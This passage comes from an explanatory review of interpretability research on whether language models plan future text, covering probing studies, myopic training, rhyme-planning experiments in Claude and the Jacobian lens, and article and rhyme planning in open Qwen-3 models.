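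The method's accuracy was 44% on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", and slightly higher elsewhere, so its success doesn't depend on completing stock names. Information about upcoming tokens is therefore fairly widespread, though Pal and colleagues looked no more than four tokens ahead, and Ma and Rui, using probes on ordinary text, found none eight tokens ahead.

### Whole answers and whole paragraphs

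Exact tokens may be the wrong thing to look for at longer range. A writer can know that an essay will be long and will end by recommending option B without knowing its fiftieth word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, therefore probed for properties of the entire answer. They took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict six properties:

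- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct (a later section takes this up)
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and their base models. Each model always picked its most likely token, so every prompt had one answer to predict. The probes beat random guessing on all the classification tasks, and their estimates of length and number of steps correlated with the true values, more strongly in the chat models than in the base models. Hanna and Ameisen later repeated the animal task, with four animals to choose from, and got an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed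 cases against false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B. Some models in the newer Qwen-3 family scored below 0.5.

The probes also worked on prompts from a different dataset, though less accurately, so they had not just learned the quirks of the first. The probes predicted an answer's length much better than the model did when the researchers asked it for an estimate. Dong and colleagues take this gap as a sign that models encode more of a plan than they can report.

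Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at later points in the answer. Accuracy in predicting the story's animal and whether an answer would be correct started high, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model outlines its answer, then concentrates on local wording, then returns to the outline as the context fills in. The dip could instead come from the probes, because they were trained at the end of the prompt and a model may encode the same information differently in the middle of a sentence.

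Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the next paragraph as readable text. They used Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model, and saved its activations at the blank line between two paragraphs. One of their decoders puts these activations at the blank line of an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model write. The other is a linear map, trained on the model's own outputs, from the activations to a vector that a separate program called SONAR can turn back into text. They then compared the decoded paragraphs with the real ones, using the cosine similarity of text embeddings and a language model as judge:

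| Source of the paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject or better | Moderate shared detail or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in an empty prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| The model with all the earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

An empty prompt without the activations scored 0.20 on similarity and produced a related subject 4% of the time. An empty prompt with the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. The activations at the blank line are therefore roughly as useful for predicting the coming paragraph as its first five tokens. Its subject is much easier to recover from them than its details. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the complete answer from the end of the prompt, they got the subject at least moderately right in 54% of cases but recovered very little else.

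Another experiment tested when the next topic appears in the activations. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture, and decoded the activations one token at a time around the break. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the line and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is fairly short-sighted and mostly attends to the paragraph it is writing. However, the decoder is better at finding what comes next than what comes later, because it works by having the model continue from the saved activation. If the activation comes from the middle of a sentence about blockchain, the model will continue writing about blockchain, even if the same activation also holds information about the Mayans.

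### Predictable without a plan

A probe can predict future text from an activation that does not represent that text. Hanna and Ameisen's counting model, for example, writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written "4", its activation needs to hold only the current number. A probe trained to predict the number three places ahead will still learn to output "10", because "10" always comes three numbers after "4" in its training data. The probe extrapolates from "4", and the model may never have represented "10". Successful decoding is therefore not enough to establish planning, although Pochinkov and colleagues say that planning at a given scale exists if the content at that scale is decodable in advance, and Dong and colleagues treat a successful probe as evidence of "response planning".

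The same thing could happen with Dong and colleagues' tasks. Suppose an activation encodes that the prompt is a broad question about oceans. If the model tends to answer broad questions at length, a probe can learn the connection and predict a long answer, whether or not the model has planned the length. Similarly, a story that opens by a pond is more likely to feature a duck than a camel, so a probe could use the setting to predict the animal. Random guessing is therefore a weak baseline. A better one would be a predictor given the prompt but not the model's activations, because a probe that did no better would tell us little about the model. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a complex enough probe may infer plans that are not there. A simple probe reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because even a linear map can learn that paragraphs on kidney disease tend to follow other paragraphs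 on kidneys.

Even if the information is in the activations, the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the animal task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's final-token activations into the first at every layer. If those activations held the model's choice of animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first prompt's story.

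It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested. In more than 70%, the original animal stayed unchanged. The text leading up to the animal also gave little sign of planning. In one example, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but that description fits many animals. The model seems to pick the animal when it reaches the noun, using the same opening sentence that allowed the probe to predict it.

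This is good evidence that Dong and colleagues' probe had not found a plan at the end of the prompt, but weaker evidence that there was no plan anywhere. The patch replaces only one position in the prompt, so a choice that the model had stored elsewhere, such as at the end of the story's first sentence, would survive. Hanna and Ameisen allow that several features might jointly determine the animal, and they note that the intervention worked better in Llama-3-8B, the one model that Dong and colleagues also tested, than in the others. They tested only one of the six properties. A model that has worked out the answer to a multiple-choice question before it starts explaining might well behave differently, because the options are fixed and one is usually much better than the rest.

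### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways an activation could come to hold information that the model uses later, which it calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only for later tokens. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes features that help it predict the next token, and the same features happen to be useful at later positions.

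To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed the training. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but one can write $\theta_i$ for the copy at work at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the expected error in the prediction made at position $j$. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust the weights, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

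The terms with $i = j$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $i < j$ encourage pre-caching by adjusting the computation at one position to reduce the error at a later one. Wu and colleagues' myopic training removes the $i < j$ terms. The model can still learn how best to read its earlier activations through attention, but training no longer adjusts the computation at earlier positions to make those activations more useful later. The increase in error compared with ordinary training, which they call the myopia gap, therefore measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

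They first built a task that demands it. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a random bit that equals 1 with probability $p$. If the bit is 0, the correct output is just $x_n$. If it is 1, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

The sensible strategy is to compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives, even though the current output doesn't depend on it, so that later positions can add up the stored values. Otherwise a later position has to compute ten sines at once, which is too much for a two-layer network.

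The ordinary network learned to pre-cache the sines. After the first layer, a linear probe could read $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at position $n$. The probe could not have computed the sine from $x_n$ alone, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10\,x_n)$ have almost no linear relation. Across four values of $p$, the ordinary network's error (divided by $p$) was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic network's was between 0.97 and 1.26, and a network that always outputs zero would score 1.26. Pre-caching appeared even at $p = 0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine.

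Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary network got the product exactly right 99% of the time and the myopic network 26%. They also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros, which add no information but give the network more positions at which to compute. With more padding, the ordinary network improved to 99% on products of two five-digit numbers, while the myopic network fell from 39% to 5%. Myopic training did not reward the network for using the zeros to prepare for later digits, and the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

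The results for ordinary language were quite different. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch with both ordinary and myopic training. The average error per token (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, without any training to prepare for later tokens. In a model of this size, most of the information that later tokens use seems to be breadcrumbs, features computed to predict the next token that also help with later ones.

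They then measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. They trained another model only to predict the next token, using past activations from the ordinary model. Its error was 3.26, about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the effect is very small.

The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, an open family that Wu and colleagues tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and they call pre-caching "non-negligible" in the largest. This result is harder to interpret because training the bigger models from scratch would have needed far more data, so the researchers continued training finished models in the two ways instead. Those models had already learned whatever pre-caching ordinary training teaches. Some of the gap may come from disrupting patterns that a model trained myopically from the start would never have learned,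 and some pre-caching may have survived the extra training. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so neither experiment could detect preparation for text further ahead than that.

A later study, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), also found that how much a model's activations reveal about future tokens depends on the task. It used a different method, compressing the activations into a short code and estimating how much information the code contains about each future token. This information faded steadily with distance on text from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high on a task that a model can solve more easily by working backwards from the end.

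Whether a model uses pre-caching or breadcrumbs doesn't determine whether it plans in the sense of claim 3. Storing a sine for later use is pre-caching, but the sine doesn't represent a goal. But backward planning often affects the next word, as when an early representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an". Myopic training would reward this representation because it improves the current prediction. A small myopia gap therefore means that the model does little preparation at the expense of its current prediction, though it may still plan.

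### Whether next-token training rewards foresight

The terms with $i < j$ are a reply to the simplest version of an older argument, which holds that next-token training can't produce foresight because it scores each prediction only on the token that comes next. But when Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient over the training of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, these terms were consistently smaller than the part for the current prediction.

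A better version of the argument is that the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during next-token training, because it always sees the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself (teacher forcing). If it fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a", it is penalized for that one error, and then the training text supplies "an". It also can't gain by choosing a word that makes the rest of the text easier to predict, since its choices don't change the text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, where early mistakes do have consequences, might increase it. The experiments on myopic training provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because they compare two kinds of next-token training.

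There is also an argument in the other direction. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, cite a theoretical result by Blondel and colleagues that learning to predict the next token is equivalent to learning to model whole sequences. If $I$ is the prompt and $s$ ranges over complete responses, the correct probability of the next token $x$ is

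$$P(x \mid I) = \sum_s P(x \mid s)\,P(s \mid I)$$

After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct probability of "an" is the total probability of all continuations that begin with "an", including "an accountant" and "an auditor". On this view, a model that predicts the next token perfectly has accounted for every possible ending.

This is true of the probabilities, but it doesn't show how a network computes them. A network might represent likely professions and derive the article from them. Or it might have learned directly that "an" is common after sentences about financial records, without representing any profession. Both networks could give "an" the same probability, so we can't tell from the equation which kind training produces.

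### When the early plan changes

Yan and colleagues start from a puzzle. If training teaches models to take whole sequences into account, why do probes find so little beyond the next few tokens? They suggest that a model may plan the whole response and then change the plan as it writes. In their account, the model weighs possible responses by Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

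The first factor measures how well a response fits the prompt, and the second is the model's general preference for some responses over others. Yan and colleagues argue that prompts written by people differ subtly from the text that models produce, so a model is less certain what fits them and relies more on its general preferences at the start. As its own output accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the prompt gains influence. The plan then changes, so a probe trained on early activations would miss the later tokens even though the model had a plan all along.

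To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to produce 60 random guesses at the heights of British adults, starting from 69 different numbers. They fitted linear regressions from the activations to later guesses. Near guesses were much easier to predict than distant ones, which agrees with the earlier probing studies. But when they kept the distance at eight tokens, about three guesses ahead, the share of variance that the regression explained rose over the sequence, reaching nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen.

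The counting objection applies fully here. The models always picked the most likely token, and language models that do so often fall into repetition. If a model ends up cycling through the same few heights, its activations will predict the later ones almost perfectly, even though it has no more of a plan than a model that counts in twos. Yan and colleagues chose the task because it asks for independent guesses, but they report no check that the guesses stayed independent. Without that check, we can't tell whether the curve rises because the model's plan stabilizes or because its output becomes repetitive.

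In the second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a hidden mean and had them continue the sequence. The models' first numbers were often too low. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.91, but later ones moved close to 10. The researchers then gave Llama its own 64 numbers as context, and the first new number averaged 9.39. This fits their account, in which familiar text reduces the early bias.

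Other conditions fit it less well. With a true mean of 30, Llama's average first number went from 29.41 to 33.68, further from the true value. In Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two kinds of context was statistically significant. The experiment also measures only the numbers the models wrote, and a biased first number doesn't require a plan that later changed. A model could estimate the mean badly at first and correct itself once it has more numbers to read.

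Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested free text, where a shifting plan would matter most. Still, if plans can shift, other probes that fail at long range may have failed either because the model had no plan or because its plan had not yet reached its final form. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the early representation and tracking the effect on everything the model writes afterwards.

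## Rhyming couplets in Claude

Rhyming couplets suit this kind of experiment because the first line limits how the second can end but leaves its wording open. If a rhyme word is already active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, researchers can change it there and see how this affects both the ending and the words leading up to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

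The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model, picking its most likely token at each step, continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that important parts of the computation took place at the line break. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the subject combining at the end of the second line to produce "rabbit".

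### A replacement for the model's neurons

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so it is hard to follow a computation neuron by neuron. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it.

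Because the substitute doesn't exactly match the real model, the researchers add correction terms for each prompt to make up the difference. They also copy the attention patterns from the real model without explaining them. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard the weak contributions. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to output.

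The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change the same features in Claude itself and observe what it writes. They give most weight to effects on the output, because their intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and Claude's earlier layers.

In the graph for the carrot couplet, features at the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which in turn promote "rabbit" just before the model writes it. The carrot alone might have activated "rabbit", but carrots have nothing to do with habits, so "habit" is probably there because it rhymes.

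### Changing the rhyme at the line break

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its natural value, which removes the plan and also pushes the model away from the word. That push could have led to many other endings, but the model used "habit", the other candidate that was already active.

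The researchers also tested where the plan takes effect. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from a separate poem, at one token position at a time, and measured the probability of a different final word. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect. If the model had selected its rhyme when it reached the final word, interventions there should have had more effect. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so later positions had to retrieve the plan from there through attention.

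To find out whether the plan also influenced the words before the rhyme, the researchers computed a second graph, for the word "like". In this graph, the "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced this wording with a transition that suited "habit". The couplet therefore meets both conditions of claim 3, since the early representation affected both the final word and the words leading to it. The loss of "like" is particularly good evidence because the word has no special connection with rabbits, whereas active "rabbit" features could easily make a model mention hopping or fur without any plan to end the line with "rabbit".

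The evidence so far comes from one couplet. In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

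The injection probably did more than change the subject of the poem, because a change of subject could put "green" anywhere in the line, and the model usually put it last. The count of successes may be slightly too high, since one of the lines printed among the successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Perhaps the feature represents the animal more than the word, in which case the model was planning what idea the line would end on without having chosen the exact word.

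The 70% figure measures how often the model writes towards an ending that someone else has put at the line break. It doesn't measure how often the model puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They say the transcoder may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan. Their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their case studies as existence proofs drawn from a biased sample.

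Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the test of location used a single poem and that the original study gives no numerical steering strength. The study also relied on one hand-picked "green" feature. In one of the small open models that Jacopin tested, injecting a different feature changed the measured effect by a factor of about 10,000. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the whole experiment, because both Claude and the transcoder are proprietary. Hanna and Ameisen, as well as Maar and colleagues, report effects in open models that are consistent with the Claude result, but Jacopin found no rhyme plan at the line break in four small open models.

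### The Jacobian lens

A second Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), found planned rhymes with the Jacobian lens, a tool that doesn't need a transcoder. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The researchers applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

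Take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how much each number in a final vector changes for a small change in each number of $h_{\ell,t}$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand texts like those used in training:

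$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The condition $t' \ge t$ brings in effects on later words as well as on the next one. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own final step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

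Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts a final-layer vector into a score for each token, and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that normally precedes it. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single matrix. Each token also has its own direction in the residual stream, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. The researchers can add or remove that direction to change what the model represents.

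The lens associates a direction with "fight" if the direction makes "fight" more likely on average across many texts. Averaging separates this general tendency from the direction's effect in any one text. The lens isn't trained to predict what the model will write, so it is less likely than a trained probe to extrapolate to words that the model hasn't represented. But it still only reads activations. It shows what a direction usually does, and the model may not use the direction that way in a given poem.

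Gurnee and colleagues compared their Jacobian lens with two older lenses on several sets of prompts, including one of poems. In the poems, they looked for the planned rhyme at a point where the next token was only a line break. The Jacobian lens recovered the rhyme much more reliably than the logit lens, which applies $W_U$ directly to the activation. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's prediction of the next token, recovered almost nothing.

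The researchers acknowledge several limits of the tool. It can identify only single-token concepts, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, and even in the middle layers it sometimes returns words that the researchers can't interpret. They tried to extend it to longer words by collecting activations from passages that lead up to each word. This "template lens" works about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

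### From "fight" to "light"

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night,", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". The researchers then exchanged "fight" for "light" in the activations and left everything else in place. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the lens directions for the two words and $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, the edited activation is

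$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

The two numbers in $c$ measure how much of each word's direction the activation contains ($V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the activation was high in "fight" and low in "light", the swap makes it low in "fight" and high in "light". After the swap, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "morning light".

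The change of ending is weak evidence by itself. The direction for "light" is defined as one that tends to make the model say "light" now or later, so adding it should make that ending more likely. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative because it came before the rhyme and "morning" leads naturally to "light". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens directions store planned words that affect what the model writes before it reaches them.

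I think this example supports the conclusion less well than the carrot couplet does. The researchers made the swap at every position, including the one where the model chose "morning", so we can't tell from the swap whether the representation of "light" at the line break caused that choice. The model may have written "morning" because the swap made light part of the poem's subject, and only then completed the familiar phrase "morning light", which happens to rhyme with "night". The original reading is open to a similar doubt, because a line about a soldier might bring "fight" to mind even in a poem that didn't rhyme.

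The lens shows which concepts are present but not how they relate to each other, as Gurnee and colleagues note. If the lens shows "fight" at the line break, we still can't tell whether the model represents it as the last word of the next line or as what soldiers do.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, says that swapping the planned word changes "the whole line", but only the last two words changed in the published example. This is a single example, although similar swaps worked in many of the factual questions the researchers tested, such as one that depends on identifying a spider. The two Claude studies share several authors, including Lindsey and Gurnee, and both examine Anthropic's own models, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

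### Poetry with the active concepts removed

Swapping one word tests whether the model responds to a new plan. To find out how much it relies on these representations, Gurnee and colleagues removed them. At each token position, across a band of layers, they identified the ten most active lens directions and deleted the activation's component along each one. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would affect its internal reasoning without directly blocking the words it was about to write.

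The procedure is a sensible way to study rhyme because it can delete the representation of a planned rhyme early in a line, when that word is unlikely to come next. At the end of the line, the word should be among the likely next tokens, so the procedure leaves its representation alone. A model that selects its rhymes only at the end would therefore keep the representation it needs most.

The researchers ran this test on fourteen tasks. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but its sonnet-writing score fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model with nothing removed. Anthropic describes this as a loss of performance in "rhyming poetry-writing".

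The result does not establish that the model lost the ability to rhyme. A sonnet also has to keep to a metre and develop a thought over fourteen lines, so a poor score could have other causes. The deletion removed the ten most active concepts, whether or not they related to rhyme, and these would often include the poem's subject. Performance on translation and summarisation, which don't normally require rhyme, also fell below the smaller model's.

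Some evidence suggests that the damage was more specific than a general loss of writing ability. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the ten most active directions in a smaller range of middle layers while the model wrote stories, and the stories' quality scores fell only slightly. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the layers and the scoring may differ. A more decisive test would delete only the planned rhyme, only at the line break, and count how many couplets still rhyme.

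Even if the model kept rhyming after such a deletion, it might still have a plan that the lens doesn't capture. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in a different task, in which a model continues a text with lines of about equal length. It has to track the number of characters to break each line in the right place. When they asked the model for the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. When they asked it only to continue the text, no numbers appeared, and the same swap didn't move the line breaks. The model must have been tracking the length in some other form, and it might store a well-practised rhyme that way too.

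### Two candidates and no sign of a comparison

Lindsey and colleagues say that the model is "considering multiple alternatives" when "rabbit" and "habit" are both active. This could mean that both words are available and the stronger one wins, which their experiments support. It could also mean that the model works out what line each word would produce and prefers the better one, which amounts to claim 4, but their experiments don't show that.

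Several words can be active together without any deliberation. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a list of animals, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" after only the word "shark". "Shark" had activated words associated with it, and the model did not have to choose among them. A rhyming sound could activate "rabbit" and "habit" in much the same way, and the word "carrot" could then make "rabbit" the stronger of the two.

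A network can also make a sharp choice between candidates without computing where each one leads. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. The network was choosing between interpretations of an input, though, and may not choose a rhyme the same way.

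In the carrot couplet, every measured influence runs from the ending to the rest of the line. "Rabbit" promotes the comparison, and suppressing "rabbit" changes the wording. Look-ahead would also need an influence in the other direction. Before the model settled on "rabbit", a rough version of "like a starving rabbit", or at least an estimate of how well such a line would read, would have to make the word more or less likely to be chosen. The couplet's graph has no such step, but this is only weak evidence against look-ahead, because the researchers prune their graphs and the transcoder doesn't capture everything the model does.

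The injections into other poems also give little sign that the model evaluates endings. The model originally followed the opening line "There once was a bot named Claude" with "Whose responses were never flawed". With "green" injected, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme and makes little sense. A model that judged endings by the lines they produce would have had good reason to reject this one. However, an artificial signal may override a judgement the model would normally make, and the model may have rejected the ending in some of the 30% of cases where the injection failed.

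The model could still choose good endings without looking ahead. Words that fit a poem's subject usually lead to better lines, so a model that has learned to favour them gets much of the benefit of comparing possible lines without composing any. This preference alone may explain why the model chooses "rabbit" over "habit".

One could test whether the model compares candidate rhymes by making one of them harder to reach. Suppose the prompt forbids similes in the second line. "Rabbit" still rhymes and still goes with carrots, but the model can no longer lead up to it with "like a starving". If "rabbit" then became weaker than "habit" at the line break, the difficulty of writing towards it might be affecting the choice. But the instruction could also weaken "rabbit" through some learned association, so a firm answer would still require editing the model's representation, if it has one, of the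 line that would end in "rabbit".

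## Articles and rhymes in open models

The smallest plan a language model could make spans two words, such as "an accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is". Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this to look for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They looked inside five models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (written 0.6B, 1.7B and so on), to also test whether planning depends on size.

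### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The test sentences described 108 professions and 350 other things, and about three-quarters of them called for "a". All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of those sentences, but a model that always wrote "a" regardless of the noun would have scored 100%. The sentences that need "an" are therefore a better test of whether a model takes the noun into account. The two smallest models wrote "a" in these too. The 4B model did better, the 8B model did better still, and only the 14B model got more than 80% right.

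A second task makes it unlikely that the small models failed because they couldn't work out the noun. Given "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", a model has to do the subtraction before it can choose between "is" and "are". Models under 8B mostly failed when the answer was "is", while the 8B and 14B models always got it right. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, the small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb. After a wrong verb, the 14B model often changed the number to match it.

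To find out how the larger models choose, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, as in the Claude study, but with a separate one for each layer. They looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the coming noun. They counted a feature as representing the noun if it promoted the noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, an "accounting" feature activates features that promote "accountant", and these activate others that promote "an".

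They then changed the noun features. Setting these features to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in sentences that it had got wrong made "an" much more likely. This worked in the 4B and 8B models too. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default and use the noun only to switch to "an". Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally hurt performance, but boosting random features never helped.

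A noun feature could favour "an" without any planning. If the direction for "accountant" happened to overlap with the direction that makes the model write "an", the feature would raise the article's probability directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with all other features frozen, which left only these direct effects. Zeroing the noun features then did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. The noun features must therefore affect the article mainly through intermediate features, such as those for saying "an".

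It is also possible that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the model also seems to plan. Together, the experiments are good evidence for claim 3, because the representation of the noun arose naturally and removing it changed an earlier word. But the model only has to plan one word past the article.

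The 4B and 8B models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer noun features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The 14B model had many such features active in both cases.

The ability also varies between languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. Chinese nouns take measure words, like "head" in "ten head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten Chinese sentences and swapped the noun features between them. This produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did better. They conclude that models learn to plan task by task, without acquiring a general planning mechanism.

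### The same choice in 23 models

Maar and colleagues studied articles and rhymes with a simpler tool, which let them cover 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The tool is steering, as described earlier. The vector from one kind of prompt, $C_1$, to another, $C_2$, is

$$s_{C_1 \to C_2} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{C_2} - \bar{x}_{C_1})$$

where $\bar{x}_{C}$ is the mean activation over training prompts of kind $C$, at one layer and one position. For each model and each pair of categories, they keep the layer and position where steering works best, so their figures show how far a well-chosen intervention can go.

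With this method, even the 1B models changed their choice of article, which seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, whose smallest models never wrote "an". The prompts may explain the difference. Maar and colleagues begin each prompt with two worked examples, one answered "a bicycle" and the other "an airplane". Hanna and Ameisen begin with one example drawn at random from their sentences, so it usually contains "a", and a small model may repeat the article in the example. Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. They measured changes in how often a model writes each article, and these can occur even if the model often chooses the wrong one.

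The researchers also tried a version of the is/are task on Gemma3 27B, with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there". Steering at the question mark towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. The steering vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb, because the verb alone was not enough to change the number. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt themselves, the model never continued with "1". However, this question was unusually easy to steer. Across questions with the answer 3, steering produced "1" only about 9% of the time.

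### How Qwen-3 finishes a couplet

In a couplet, the rhyme comes several words after the line break. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen-3 models complete the couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels, as in "craze" and "page", also counted.

Its transcoder graphs suggest more improvisation than Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. The first line of one couplet ends in "stayed", and the model completes it with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The rhyme has little influence on the first half of this line. Then features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where these features eventually produce "laid".

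Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by changing the features that represent an approaching line end. When they boosted these features early in the second line, the models above 0.6B rhymed more than two words sooner than usual, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features made these models rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had originally rhymed correctly.

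The model still had access to the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, so it could have used that sound to plan. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that sound and boosted those for a sound from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, and by more than when the researchers sampled a different completion at random.

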